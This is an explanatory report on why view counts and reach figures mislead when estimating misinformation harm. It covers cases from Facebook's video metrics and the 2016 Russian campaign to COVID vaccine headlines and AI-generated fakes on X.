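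X's counter has recorded views that are hard to explain. In February 2023, a post by the journalist Taylor Lorenz from a locked account with no followers showed 59 views in under a minute. Kapwing's *How to See Twitter View Count and What It Means* cites the case as evidence that the counter was unreliable. X counts authors' views of their own posts, but Lorenz's own views are unlikely to account for all 59.

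In the best-known counting error, Facebook admitted in September 2016 that it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had divided everyone's total viewing time by only the number of people who watched for at least three seconds. Suppose people spent 6,000,000 seconds in total on the fake video above. Dividing that by all 1,000,000 starts gives an average of 6 seconds, while dividing it by the 300,000 plays that lasted at least three seconds gives 20 seconds.

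Facebook paid $40 million to settle a lawsuit by advertisers, who alleged that its figures were inflated by up to 900%. The error Facebook admitted was in the average viewing time, not the number of views. Later accounts have misreported this. Tubefilter, for example, wrote in 2020 that Facebook had been fined $40 million for inflating view counts by up to 900%.

View counts can also leave out real viewers. In August 2025, many YouTube creators saw their views fall suddenly without a matching fall in likes. Dan Besser of the technology channel Linus Tech Tips found the same break in the ratio of views to likes on several channels (Geerling, *YouTube views are down (don't panic)*). *Digging deeper into YouTube's view count discrepancy* (Geerling, 2025) connects the break to ad blockers that stopped browsers from contacting the two web addresses YouTube uses to count a view. By September 19,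 Geerling's desktop views had returned almost to their earlier level. A study of AI videos that covered those weeks could have found a decline in viewing that never happened, especially among audiences who often use ad blockers.

Data for researchers can also lag behind the public counter. TikTok warns that view counts in its research database can take up to 10 days to update. Bai and Gu (2026) found in *Harnessing big data hindered by bias* that the database gave systematically lower view counts than manual collection. The delay matters most for a new fake, which may gain most of its views in its first few days.

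### What the headline totals for AI video count

Some of the largest figures for AI video are totals for whole channels. In its *AI Slop Report* of November 2025, the video-editing software company Kapwing identified 278 YouTube channels that consisted entirely of AI slop and put their combined total at 63 billion views. This is the sum of the channels' lifetime public view counts, and at about eight views for every person on earth, it cannot be a number of people. It includes long videos, whose views are counted under YouTube's old, undisclosed rule, and Shorts, whose views after March 31, 2025 are counted from the first frame. The total also does not measure misinformation, since many slop videos, such as those about cartoon animals, make no factual claims.

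BBC Verify's figure of hundreds of millions of views for AI fakes of the Iran war comes closer to measuring misinformation, because it covers false depictions of real events. But it combines views of videos with views of satellite images. An image has no first frame to play, so a view of one means only that someone opened it or that it appeared on a screen.

View totals for a hashtag, the label that users attach to posts on a subject, are even looser. In 2020, Tubefilter reported on a restaurant chain's advertising campaign whose hashtag TikTok credited with 3.9 billion views in four months. TikTok had added up the views of every video that used the hashtag, including videos the chain had not made. The campaign ran only in the United States, where TikTok had about 26.5 million monthly users. Tubefilter calculated that each user would have had to watch 38 times, but the division gives about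 147 times, or 37 times a month. Some of those views may have come from abroad, and others from videos that looped or started automatically as users swiped through the feed. Researchers could similarly overestimate exposure to AI-generated fakes by relying on the total for a hashtag attached to them.

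## Russian posts in the 2016 US election: the figure of 126 million people

In 2017, Facebook estimated that 126 million people may have received posts from the Internet Research Agency, an organization with close links to the Russian government whose staff posed as Americans online. The estimate is one of the most widely quoted exposure figures for online propaganda, and it predates generative AI. The case is still useful for judging AI-generated misinformation because researchers later compared what appeared in individual Americans' feeds with changes in those people's opinions and votes.

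### How Facebook arrived at 126 million

The figures come from *Testimony of Colin Stretch* (2017), which Facebook's general counsel gave to a Senate committee. The Internet Research Agency ran about 120 Facebook Pages, which published more than 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017. Facebook estimated that about 29 million people received some of these posts directly in their News Feeds. After including people who might have received posts because other users shared or liked them, its best estimate was that about 126 million people "may have been served" something from the Pages at least once. Sharing and liking therefore account for more than three-quarters of the total.

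Stretch told senators that the estimates came from modeling, not actual counts, according to Fortune (2017). Fortune also reported the company's estimate for Instagram, which was 20 million people. Facebook stressed that not all of the 126 million had necessarily read the posts, Refinery29 (2017) reported.

In the same testimony, Stretch put the agency's content at about 0.004% of everything in News Feed, or roughly 1 item in 23,000, which makes the campaign look negligible. Americans received more than 33 trillion News Feed stories over the period, so this share comes to about 1.4 billion deliveries, or about 11 for each of the 126 million people over more than two years. The average American user received about 220 stories a day, so 11 stories is a twentieth of one day's feed. This calculation assumes that the 0.004% includes shared posts as well as originals, which the testimony leaves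 unclear.

Neither number measures harm well. The 126 million total counts a person who received one post the same as a person who received a thousand. The 0.004% share depends on how much unrelated material people received. If Americans had received twice as many stories from friends and family, the share would have roughly halved, even with the same Russian posts reaching the same people.

The 126 million figure also covers posts that could not have affected the election. Stretch reported that 56% of impressions of the agency's paid ads came after election day. The testimony has no such breakdown for the unpaid posts, so an unknown number of the 126 million people may have received their first one after voting. The total also includes people who received any post from the Pages, whether true, false or a matter of opinion, so it does not measure exposure to misinformation alone.

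Some news reports omitted these qualifications. The Week's *Facebook now estimates that Russian trolls reached more than half of U.S. users* compared the 126 million with Facebook's 213 million monthly US users and concluded that Russian ads had reached more than half of them during the election. But Facebook estimated that only 11.4 million people saw any of the agency's ads, and the 126 million figure covered a period that ended nine months after the vote.

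### Why Twitter's figures are not comparable

Twitter gave Congress a count of impressions instead of people. It found nearly 37,000 automated accounts with Russian links, whose election-related tweets received 288 million impressions between September 1 and November 15, 2016. Rappler (2017) reported this as potentially 288 million people, more than the adult population of the United States.

In January 2018, Twitter's acting general counsel raised the count to 454.7 million impressions from 50,258 accounts in *Sean Edgett's Answers to Questions for the Record* (2018). This total covers only the first seven days after each tweet. Most of the accounts were not known to belong to the Internet Research Agency. Twitter (2018) attributed 3,841 accounts to the agency and found that only about 8.4% of their tweets concerned the election.

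Twitter's figure of 1.4 million is the number of people in the United States whom the company notified about having interacted with the agency's accounts. According to BuzzFeed News, they had retweeted, quoted, replied to, mentioned or liked the agency's content. Twitter warned that it would not notify everyone who had seen the content.

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, tried to produce a Twitter figure more comparable to Facebook's. In their sample of US Twitter users, 63% had at least one post from the agency in their feeds during the eight months before the election. Applying that share to about 51 million American users gives 32 million people potentially exposed. Eady and colleagues also describe the 1.4 million as interactions and say Twitter never updated its 288 million, but Twitter's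 documents contradict both claims.

| Figure | What it counts | Whose content | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million, Facebook | People who may have received at least one item | The agency's Pages | January 2015 to August 2017 |
| 454.7 million, Twitter (first reported as 288 million) | Impressions of election-related tweets | Automated accounts with Russian links | September 1 to November 15, 2016 |
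| 1.4 million, Twitter | People notified that they had interacted with the accounts | The agency's accounts | The election period |
| 32 million, Eady and colleagues | Twitter users with at least one post in their feeds | The agency's accounts | Eight months before the election |

The companies' percentages also use different denominators. The tweets in Edgett's total received 0.49% of impressions of all election-related tweets, while Facebook's 0.004% is a share of everything in News Feed. Twitter's percentage is more than 100 times larger, but that does not show that the Russian campaign was 100 times more prominent on Twitter.

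### What appeared in 1,496 people's feeds

Eady and colleagues used data on individuals rather than company totals. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in three waves between April and late October 2016, then asked them after the election whether and how they had voted. With the respondents' consent, the researchers identified the accounts each person followed and collected everything those accounts posted or retweeted over eight months. They then searched these 1.2 billion posts for content from accounts that Twitter had linked to foreign influence campaigns.

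They found 786,634 such posts, about 86% of them Russian. That is an average of roughly 450 Russian posts per respondent, but hardly anyone's feed contained close to that many. About 15 people, or 1% of respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposures, and 10% of respondents accounted for 98%. On these figures, the 15 averaged more than 30,000 Russian posts each over the eight months, and the least exposed 90% of respondents averaged about ten.

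Exposure to posts on Twitter is usually concentrated among some users, but less than it was for the Russian posts. The most exposed 1% accounted for 24% of exposures to posts by domestic news media and 37% of exposures to posts by politicians. Most people received the Russian posts without choosing to. By election day, 75% to 80% of exposures to them came through retweets, mainly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed.

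In the last month of the campaign, when the agency was most active, respondents had an average of about 4 Russian posts a day in their feeds, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. In every week of that month, at least half of the respondents had no Russian posts in their feeds.

The agency's posts went mostly to people who already leaned toward its preferred candidate, Donald Trump. Respondents who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. The link between party and exposure remained after the researchers adjusted for demographics and how much people used social media.

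### Changes in attitudes and votes

The researchers looked for effects by comparing each person's answers before the campaign with their answers just before the election. The questions covered political ideology and eight issues, such as tariffs on China and a wall on the Mexican border. Respondents also placed Trump and Hillary Clinton on the same scales, which showed how far apart they thought the candidates were. People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move toward Trump's positions or come to see the candidates as further apart.

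A study can fail to find an effect because its sample is too small, so Eady and colleagues also ran equivalence tests, which check whether the data can rule out an effect larger than a chosen size. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, they ruled out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). The estimates averaged about 0.05 standard deviations.

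The limit of 0.2 is wide. Eady and colleagues cite field experiments in which targeted issue advertisements shifted opinions by about 0.01 standard deviations. Russian posts could have had ten times that effect and still fallen within the limit. The study provides good evidence against a large change in attitudes, but it could not have detected a change of the size that political advertising usually produces.

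The estimates for voting are also close to zero. Compared with no exposure, the observed exposure was associated with a 0.18-point fall in support for Trump, with a 90% interval from a fall of 1.15 points to a rise of 0.78. Two other measures gave falls of about 0.4 points. One compared people's rankings of the candidates in April and late October. The other also included people who switched to a third party or did not vote, so it could have detected an effect on turnout.

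People who already preferred Trump could not switch to him, which could have hidden an effect among the most exposed group. Eady and colleagues therefore fitted a second model that accounted for each person's starting preference, and the results were much the same.

The study compares its interval with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, one of several states that Clinton would have needed to win. The interval describes Twitter users, who made up about 21% of American adults. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else and nobody else was affected, a shift of 0.78 points among them, the top of the interval, would change the overall margin by about 0.33 points, since a voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes. That is less than half of Trump's lead in Wisconsin.

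These results do not establish cause and effect, because the researchers could not randomly assign people to see Russian posts, and people who follow accounts that retweet such material differ from people who don't. Comparing each person with their earlier self removes fixed differences between people, but not differences that develop during a campaign.

The study also measured only potential exposure. The 1.2 billion posts come to more than 3,000 per respondent per day, far more than anyone reads. Respondents must have seen only a small fraction of the Russian posts in the data, and the researchers could not tell which ones. If many respondents with high potential exposure saw few of the posts, the study could have underestimated the effect of seeing one.

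Eady and colleagues studied only Twitter, so their results do not show what happened among the 126 million people on Facebook. They did not study the theft and release of Democratic emails, a separate part of the Russian effort. They also warn of second-order effects, meaning harm caused by the public's reaction to a campaign. Talk of Russian interference led some Americans to doubt that Trump's presidency was legitimate, and they suggest that this distrust may have made people readier to accept claims of voter fraud in 2020. If so, headlines about 126 million people may have caused some of the harm by making the campaign seem more successful than it was.

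### The dispute over low exposure

Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, argue that public debate overstates exposure to false and extreme content, and they use the Russian campaign as an example. They note that the press quoted the 126 million widely and paid far less attention to the 0.004%. They also argue that commentators quote large totals without saying how much content a platform carries or how much else each person sees, use averages that a few heavy users have pulled up, and treat engagement as if it measured exposure.

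Their review found similar concentration elsewhere. Less than 1% of Americans consumed 85% of vaccine-skeptical content between 2016 and 2019, and 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. The review also cites a Facebook study in which fake news websites received 7.0% of clicks on widely shared links, compared with 2.5% in representative data. An analyst who looked only at widely shared links would therefore have overestimated fake news websites' share of clicks by a factor of nearly three.

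Budak and colleagues argue that the greatest risk from misinformation is among the small groups who consume the most false and extreme content, and that platforms should be accountable for what reaches those groups.

The Russian case fits only part of this argument. Most of the people who saw the most Russian posts already supported Trump, so they were the least likely to change their votes because of them. An undecided voter who saw three posts could have been easier to persuade than a committed supporter who saw three thousand. The heaviest recipients matter more if the harm comes from committed people who are ready to act. To decide which group matters more, an analyst would need to weight exposure by its likely effect on each group.

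The issue of *Nature* that carried this paper also published a commentary calling online misinformation a "bigger threat to democracy" than people think, according to Scientific American. In December 2024, Ecker, Tay and colleagues, including the psychologists Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, published a fuller reply, *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored* (2024). They dispute the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it has no causal influence on political or behavioral outcomes. They argue that its prevalence is not negligible under "reasonably inclusive definitions" and that it affects important beliefs and behaviors.

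Pasquetto, Lim and Bradshaw (2024) make a similar point about definitions in *Misinformed about misinformation*. They argue that exposure looks low when researchers count only false claims from unreliable "click-bait" sources, and that the effects look much larger when researchers include highly partisan content from mainstream outlets. They misdescribe Budak and colleagues' paper, which reviews many studies and does not measure click-bait itself. But their criticism still applies to much of the evidence in the review, because most of the studies, as Budak and colleagues acknowledge, classify whole websites as trustworthy or not. Such studies count true stories from unreliable sites as misinformation and miss false stories from reliable ones.

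A wider definition does not by itself prove more harm. Partisan but accurate reporting may mislead some readers by omission, but researchers would still have to show that it did. For AI-generated content, they can likewise count only items that make a false claim, or everything from accounts that post AI fakes. The second method would repeat a weakness of the 126 million figure, which covered every post from the agency's Pages.

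The disagreement about causes is partly about which outcome to measure. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs but considerably smaller ones on attitudes. Eady and colleagues measured attitudes and votes, but not belief in particular false claims. Their respondents could have picked up false beliefs from the Russian posts without changing their minds about tariffs or Trump. The 2016 findings are therefore compatible with misinformation changing beliefs, but evidence of that effect does not show that the Russian posts changed votes.

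Other researchers agree that misinformation should not be ignored but doubt that it causes much of the behavior people blame on it. *Misinformation is a symptom*, a commentary on the paper by Ecker and colleagues, accepts that false claims shape people's specific beliefs, such as that vaccines cause autism. But it attributes the appeal of such claims to deeper problems, including polarization and mistrust, and argues that a false belief about vaccines may not be why someone refuses them.

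*Thinking clearly about misinformation* answers this argument well by pointing out that a symptom can have effects of its own. For example, distrust might make people receptive to misinformation, which might then deepen their distrust. Evidence of underlying distrust therefore does not settle the question for either side, and an answer requires measuring the marginal effect of the misinformation. Eady and colleagues come closest to measuring that effect on votes in 2016, and they found no sign of one.

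Their study could not have detected rare but severe harm. If the Russian posts had led one in every 10,000 exposed users to threaten or attack someone, that would be 3,200 people among the estimated 32 million potentially exposed Americans. The survey had about 940 exposed respondents, so it would be expected to include only about 0.09 such people. Average attitudes and votes would have looked the same with or without them. To find such harm, researchers would have to start from the threats and attacks and trace what the perpetrators had seen.

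## Vaccine headlines on Facebook: multiplying exposure by effect

Eady and colleagues knew which Russian posts had entered people's feeds, but they had no experiment to measure the posts' effects. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand measured how much individual headlines about COVID-19 vaccines lowered people's intention to get vaccinated. They then combined those effects with the number of Facebook users who had seen each story in early 2021. Stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false accounted for only a small part of the estimated harm.

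### The steps of the calculation

The first experiment tested vaccine misinformation that fact-checkers had debunked. According to VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation*, 8,603 Americans on a survey platform each saw either a neutral post or one of 40 false items, and answered questions before and after about their willingness to get vaccinated. Seeing one false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect varied substantially between items but did not differ significantly by age, gender, party or earlier intentions.

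The second experiment repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 vaccine articles that had been popular on Facebook, bringing the totals to 18,725 participants and 130 headlines. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which party it favored, and whether it made the vaccine sound harmful or helpful to health. Only the harm rating consistently predicted how much a headline changed vaccination intentions. Whether the story came from a mainstream or a low-quality site made no significant difference. False headlines had worse effects than true ones, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for how harmful each headline made the vaccine sound.

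The researchers could therefore estimate the effect of headlines they had not tested. They identified 13,206 links about the vaccine from the first three months of 2021 that users had shared publicly more than 100 times. They used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict each link's effect, according to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024). Facebook's data showed how many users had viewed each link.

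In symbols, the average change in intentions across the platform is:

ΔI = Σ (nⱼ × tⱼ) / U

Here nⱼ is the number of users who saw link j, tⱼ is the predicted change in intentions among those users, and U is the number of people on the platform, about 233 million for Facebook in the United States. An invented platform with 50 million users and two links shows how the audience can outweigh the effect per person:

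| Invented link | Users who saw it | Effect on those users | Fewer people intending to vaccinate | Average across the platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False story | 100,000 | −1.5 points | 1,500 | −0.003 points |
| Misleading story | 20,000,000 | −0.3 points | 60,000 | −0.12 points |

The misleading story has a fifth of the effect on each person who sees it, but 200 times as many people saw it, so its total effect is 40 times as large.

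A view in this dataset means a user had the link on their screen, whether or not they clicked. MIT Sloan notes that most people on social media probably never read past the headline. The experiments also tested headlines instead of whole articles, so the exposure data and the effects both describe roughly the same event, seeing a headline. Few view counts in news reports about AI fakes have a matching experiment like this.

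### Damage outside the flagged links

The 13,206 links received 2.7 billion views. Flagged links received 8.7 million of these, or 0.3%, and links from low-credibility sites received 5.1%. Unflagged stories implying that the vaccine was dangerous received hundreds of millions of views, according to *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance*, a report from CIDRAP, an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota. Many of these "vaccine-skeptical" stories came from mainstream outlets.

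Flagged links did more damage per view than unflagged skeptical stories. But across all US Facebook users, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points, compared with 2.28 points for the skeptical stories, a 46-fold difference. The 0.05 estimate is consistent with the flagged links' exposure and effect per view. They had about one view for every 27 users, and at 1.5 points per view, that averages 0.056 points per user. Since the skeptical stories did less damage per view, they must have had more than 46 times as many views, or at least 400 million.

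The most-viewed link was a *Chicago Tribune* article about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. It had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. More than a fifth of Facebook's US users saw it.

Counting only flagged links would have captured about 2% of the estimated damage. A narrow definition of misinformation can therefore deflate estimated harm even if every view count is accurate.

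The share of views would also have been misleading, since flagged links accounted for 0.3% of the views but about 2% of the damage. Facebook's *How We're Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders* (2021) played down the importance of 12 people whom critics blamed for spreading vaccine misinformation by saying that they accounted for only about 0.05% of all views of vaccine content on the platform. Like Facebook's 0.004% figure for the Russian posts, this percentage depends on how much other content people saw, which here includes posts urging vaccination.

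### True headlines that mislead

The *Tribune* story accurately reported that the doctor had died and acknowledged that the cause was uncertain. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* nevertheless treats the headline as a good example of misinformation, because it implied without evidence that the vaccine had killed him. Allen and Rand argue in Scientific American's *Combating Misinformation Runs Deeper Than Swatting Away 'Fake News'* that researchers should study whatever leaves the public misinformed, including misleading headlines and statements by politicians. They suggest testing how content changes people's beliefs to decide what counts as misleading.

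The vaccine study measured intentions, and a headline can lower someone's intention to get vaccinated without giving them a false belief. For example, a reader might correctly learn that officials were investigating a death and decide to wait for the result. Some of the 2.28 points may therefore reflect caution based on true information, and an analyst who counts all 2.28 points as harm assumes that this caution was a mistake.

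The same problem arises in politics. Allen said in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024) that the most popular Facebook story before the 2020 US election was about discarded military ballots, most of them for Donald Trump. The story was real, but its headline did not mention that there were only nine ballots. An AI system could write a headline like that without stating anything false, and a count of debunked AI fakes would not include it.

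### The estimate of 3 million people

Allen and her colleagues estimated that about 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated if Facebook users had not seen the skeptical stories. Allen told Penn Engineering that this was a "back-of-the-envelope estimate." If vaccination intentions fell by 2.3 percentage points among 233 million users, about 5.4 million people lost the intention to get vaccinated. The estimate of 3 million therefore implies that about 56% of them went unvaccinated as a result.

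That percentage is hard to estimate. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2021), in *Monetary incentives increase COVID-19 vaccinations*, asked 8,286 Swedish adults about their intentions and then checked official vaccination records. In the control group, 83.2% intended to get vaccinated within 30 days, but only 71.6% did. Three psychological nudges, such as writing down arguments for vaccination, together raised intentions by 1.8 percentage points and vaccinations by 1.2 points. A payment of about $24 raised intentions by 3.7 points and vaccinations by 4.2.

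For the nudges, two-thirds of the change in intentions carried over into behavior. At that rate, 5.4 million lost intentions would mean 3.6 million lost vaccinations. But the 1.2-point rise was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The payment changed behavior slightly more than it changed intentions, so no single conversion rate works for every influence on vaccination.

People can also change their minds later. Sim, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Discrimination of a single-item scale to measure intention*, asked 1,119 British adults in January 2021 how likely they were to get a COVID-19 vaccine, on a scale from 0 to 10. In October they asked the same people whether they had been vaccinated. All 771 who had answered 9 or 10 had been, and so had 117 of the 191 who had answered 5 or lower. A headline that moved someone from 10 to 9 would probably not have changed whether they eventually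 got vaccinated. A headline could have mattered more for someone who was already doubtful.

Some of the estimated 3 million may therefore have got vaccinated late instead of never. A delay could still have harmed them by leaving them unprotected for longer during a pandemic.

The American Psychological Association's statement reports that few studies of health misinformation measure real behavior. It cites one that does, a natural comparison in Italy, which found that media coverage of the false link between autism and the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine reduced childhood immunization. The statement also reports that the average effect of health misinformation on intentions is small. Such an effect can still involve many people when the audience is as large as Facebook's.

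VaccineNation calls the result a lower bound because the data covered only links, not videos, photos and text posts uploaded directly to Facebook. Omitting those posts makes the estimate of exposure too low, but the estimate of lost vaccinations could still be too high if headlines had less effect on people scrolling through Facebook than on people taking a survey.

### Survey effects in a real feed

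Survey participants are shown a headline directly, while Facebook users can scroll past it. Dai and colleagues had this problem with a video encouraging vaccination. *Behavioural nudges increase COVID-19 vaccinations* reports that the video slightly increased interest in getting the vaccine in online experiments with 3,181 people. In their field trial, adding the video to a text-message reminder did not increase vaccinations. Only 21% of people in that trial chose to watch it, according to *Video-based messages to reduce COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy and nudge vaccination intentions*. Reading a headline takes much less effort than watching a two-minute video, so the loss of attention is probably smaller for headlines.

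Evidence from Facebook also suggests that effects measured in one setting may not transfer to another. *Behavioral nudges in social media ads show limited ability* (Çat, Chang and colleagues, 2024) tested ads encouraging vaccination on nearly 15 million people in six countries. No single message increased interest in signing up for a vaccine more than a placebo ad did in all six countries. Contrary to prominent earlier findings, telling people that 87% of the world's population had got vaccinated or planned to had no meaningful benefit in any country and backfired in Taiwan. However, these ads promoted vaccination, and a frightening headline may hold people's attention better.

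Without field data, an analyst can ask specialists how much to discount a survey effect. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) describes a survey that took this approach to political persuasion. In it, 12 academics and campaign practitioners guessed how much of a video's 16-point survey effect would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube ad.

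If every headline had half as much effect on Facebook as in the survey, the estimate of 3 million unvaccinated people would fall to 1.5 million, but the estimated damage from unflagged skeptical stories would still be 46 times that from flagged ones. Even if flagged links were ten times as damaging as the researchers estimated, the unflagged stories would still have done 4.6 times as much damage in total. The conclusion that unflagged stories mattered more is therefore much stronger than the estimate of how many people went unvaccinated.

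The method also assumes that the effects of different headlines can be added together. US users viewed vaccine links about 12 times each on average, but the experiments tested each headline alone. Suppose a user sees 20 skeptical headlines and the first lowers their intention by 0.5 points. Adding the effects gives a fall of 10 points. If each headline has half the effect of the one before, the total is just under 1 point.

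The lower figure fits the evidence that each further repetition of a claim tends to add less to belief. Over years, though, repeated messages may have effects that a single-session experiment can't detect. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues cite research on tabloid campaigns and hostility to the European Union in England, and conclude that the few long-term studies available support a lasting influence on attitudes. An experiment may also overstate the effect of a single exposure, which could fade before the person has to decide whether to book an appointment.

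Finally, the first experiment compared each false item with a neutral post. If the *Tribune* had not published its article, many users might have seen another outlet's story about the same death. The article's marginal effect could therefore be much smaller than its estimated total effect. This is less of a problem for the 3 million figure, which is an estimate of the combined effect of all the skeptical stories that Facebook users saw.

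### The receptive audience on Twitter

Tokita and colleagues also combined surveys with data on spread, but they estimated how many people were likely to believe a story, not how many would act on it. They suggest this approach for political news, which often has no single behavior to measure.

On 31 weekdays between November 2019 and February 2020, researchers selected the most popular article from each of five groups of mainstream and low-quality news sites. Six professional fact-checkers rated the articles. After the researchers dropped 16 on which the fact-checkers could not agree, 139 remained, 102 of them true and 37 false or misleading. Within 48 hours of each article's publication, about 90 Americans judged whether it was true.

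The researchers then collected tweets that linked to the articles and counted every follower of every account that shared one as exposed. From the accounts that users followed, they estimated each user's politics and sorted users into seven groups, from very liberal to very conservative. The receptive audience for article j is:

rⱼ = Σ (xᵢⱼ × pᵢⱼ)

In this formula, xᵢⱼ is the number of exposed users in political group i, and pᵢⱼ is the share of survey respondents in that group who believed the article. If an article reaches 100 liberals and 100 conservatives, and 40% of liberals and 10% of conservatives in the survey believed it, the receptive audience is 50 people.

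| Articles | Potential exposures | Exposed and likely to believe | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 false or misleading | 16.5 million | 5.8 million | 35% |
| 102 true | 492 million | 375 million | 76% |

Each user is counted once for each article they saw, so the same person can be counted several times in these figures. For the false articles, treating every exposure as a new believer would give a total almost three times too high.

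Most users exposed to the false articles were not politically extreme, but those likely to believe the articles tended to be. People were more inclined to believe articles that fitted their own politics, and many of the false articles had a strong slant. The users likely to believe true articles had much the same politics as the rest of the audience. An advertiser's measure of reach would show that a false story had a broad audience, but not that most moderates in that audience were unconvinced.

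Users likely to believe false articles also tended to see them early. The average false article reached half its eventual receptive audience within three hours and 61% within six. In the first hour, 42.8% of newly exposed users were receptive, compared with 37.7% in the 24th hour. The surveys measured belief only once, so this fall comes entirely from changes in who saw the article.

A platform that waits until a post has many views before acting may prevent much less exposure. In Tokita and colleagues' simulations, making a false article 75% less likely to appear in feeds cut exposure among likely believers by up to 68% if the platform started immediately, but by 25% or less if it waited more than ten hours.

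These are predictions about belief, because the survey respondents and the Twitter users were different people. About 90 respondents judged each article, and they were spread over seven political groups, so each group averaged 13 people per article. One person's answer could change a group's rate of belief by about 8 percentage points. The total for the 37 false articles is more reliable than the estimate for any single article because it is based on 3,394 judgments.

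The survey also lacked a control group of people who had not read the articles, so it could not separate people persuaded by an article from people who already believed its claim. The method therefore estimates how many believers saw an article, rather than the change in belief that the general formula uses.

Assuming that every follower saw each tweet makes the exposure count an upper limit for followers. It could also make the receptive share too low, since feeds probably favor posts that match a user's politics. Tokita and colleagues warn that the method may not work on YouTube or TikTok. Both platforms recommend many videos from accounts a user does not follow, so follower lists would miss much of the audience for AI-made videos.

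### The same calculation for AI-made content

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have multiplied the real audience of AI-made misinformation by its measured effect. There is more evidence on effects than on audiences. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* describes a report by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, that drew on 60 effect estimates from 24 randomized trials of generative AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that laboratory studies have found measurable changes in belief but that evidence from real-world settings remains limited. Experiments that guarantee exposure cannot provide that real-world evidence.

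*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) calculates an "impact" score for posts by adding people's likelihood of believing a post to their willingness to share it. The score leaves out how many people saw the post. Because the two parts are added, a post nobody believes can still get a high score if people are willing to share it. Allen and her colleagues multiplied exposure by effect, so a headline with no effect on vaccination intentions contributed nothing to their estimate, however many people saw it.

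*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) comes closer to the method but estimates the benefits of countermeasures instead of the harm from AI content. It takes the effect of short YouTube videos that teach people to recognize manipulation and applies it to a model of Twitter. This requires assuming that the effect transfers between platforms, lasts a month and reduces sharing in proportion to how much it reduces susceptibility. An estimate for AI fakes would need similar assumptions unless researchers measured the effects where the fakes spread.

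A full calculation would need:

- a sample of AI-made items that includes misleading but technically true ones, as well as debunked fakes;
- the number of people in each group who saw each item, counting copies, and covering the videos and images that the Facebook link data left out;
- randomized tests of how a varied subset of the items changes beliefs, with follow-up weeks later and records of behavior where possible;
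- a comparison with the human-made content that people would otherwise have seen.

The choice of comparison could change the estimated harm more than any correction to the view count. Suppose 10 million people see an AI-made image of a burning airport, and an experiment finds that it raises belief in the attack by 4 percentage points compared with a neutral picture, which implies 400,000 new believers. If an old photograph of another fire, with the same false caption, would have reached the same people and raised belief by 3 points, the AI image accounts for only 100,000 of them. It accounts for all 400,000 if nobody would have found or posted such a photograph.

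Researchers could not test every item, so they would have to predict most of the effects, as Allen and her colleagues did for about 99% of their links. An error of half a percentage point in a predicted effect would change the result by 50 people for an item seen by 10,000, but by 50,000 people for one seen by 10 million. Testing the most widely seen items would therefore remove more error than testing the same number of items at random.

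## AI-generated fakes on X and in the United Kingdom: views compared with belief

Researchers have begun collecting some of the evidence needed to estimate the harm from AI fakes. On X, AI-made posts get more views and likes than other misleading posts but look less believable. In Britain, fact-checkers judged that most of the AI fakes with over a million views had little or no potential to cause specific harm. Both findings are based on fakes that somebody noticed, and the researchers did not ask a representative group of viewers what they believed.

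### Views and believability on X

On X, users can write Community Notes explaining why a post is misleading, and X shows a note publicly only if raters with different perspectives find it helpful. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) collected 82,076 posts that had received such notes between January 2023 and January 2025. They used Gemma 3, an AI language model, to label a post AI-generated if at least one of its notes indicated that it was. This identified 6,024 AI-generated posts, about 7% of the total.

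The AI-made posts averaged 2.8 million impressions by X's count, 40% more than the 2.0 million for the other misleading posts. They also received 48% more likes and 17% more reposts. Part of the gap arose because the two groups differed in topic, format, date and type of author. After adjustment for these differences, the AI-made posts still had 12% more impressions, 19% more likes and 16% more reposts. The accounts behind them had fewer followers on average, so large followings do not explain the advantage.

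A few very popular posts raise these averages. Among AI-made posts, the standard deviation of impressions was more than three times the mean, so a typical post probably had far fewer than 2.8 million.

The researchers had Gemma 3 rate each post's believability and harmfulness as low, medium or high, based on its text and its images or video stills. Believability meant how readily people would accept the post as true, and harmfulness meant its potential to cause real-world damage, especially if people believed and acted on it.

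| Rating by the language model | AI-made posts | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Low believability | 76.8% | 61.5% |
| Medium believability | 16.9% | 32.6% |
| High believability | 6.3% | 5.9% |
| Low harmfulness | 38.1% | 27.6% |
| Medium harmfulness | 57.2% | 66.9% |
| High harmfulness | 4.7% | 5.5% |

Subject matter may explain some of the difference. Almost 19% of the AI-made posts were about entertainment, compared with 10% of the others, and only 4% were about health, compared with 11%.

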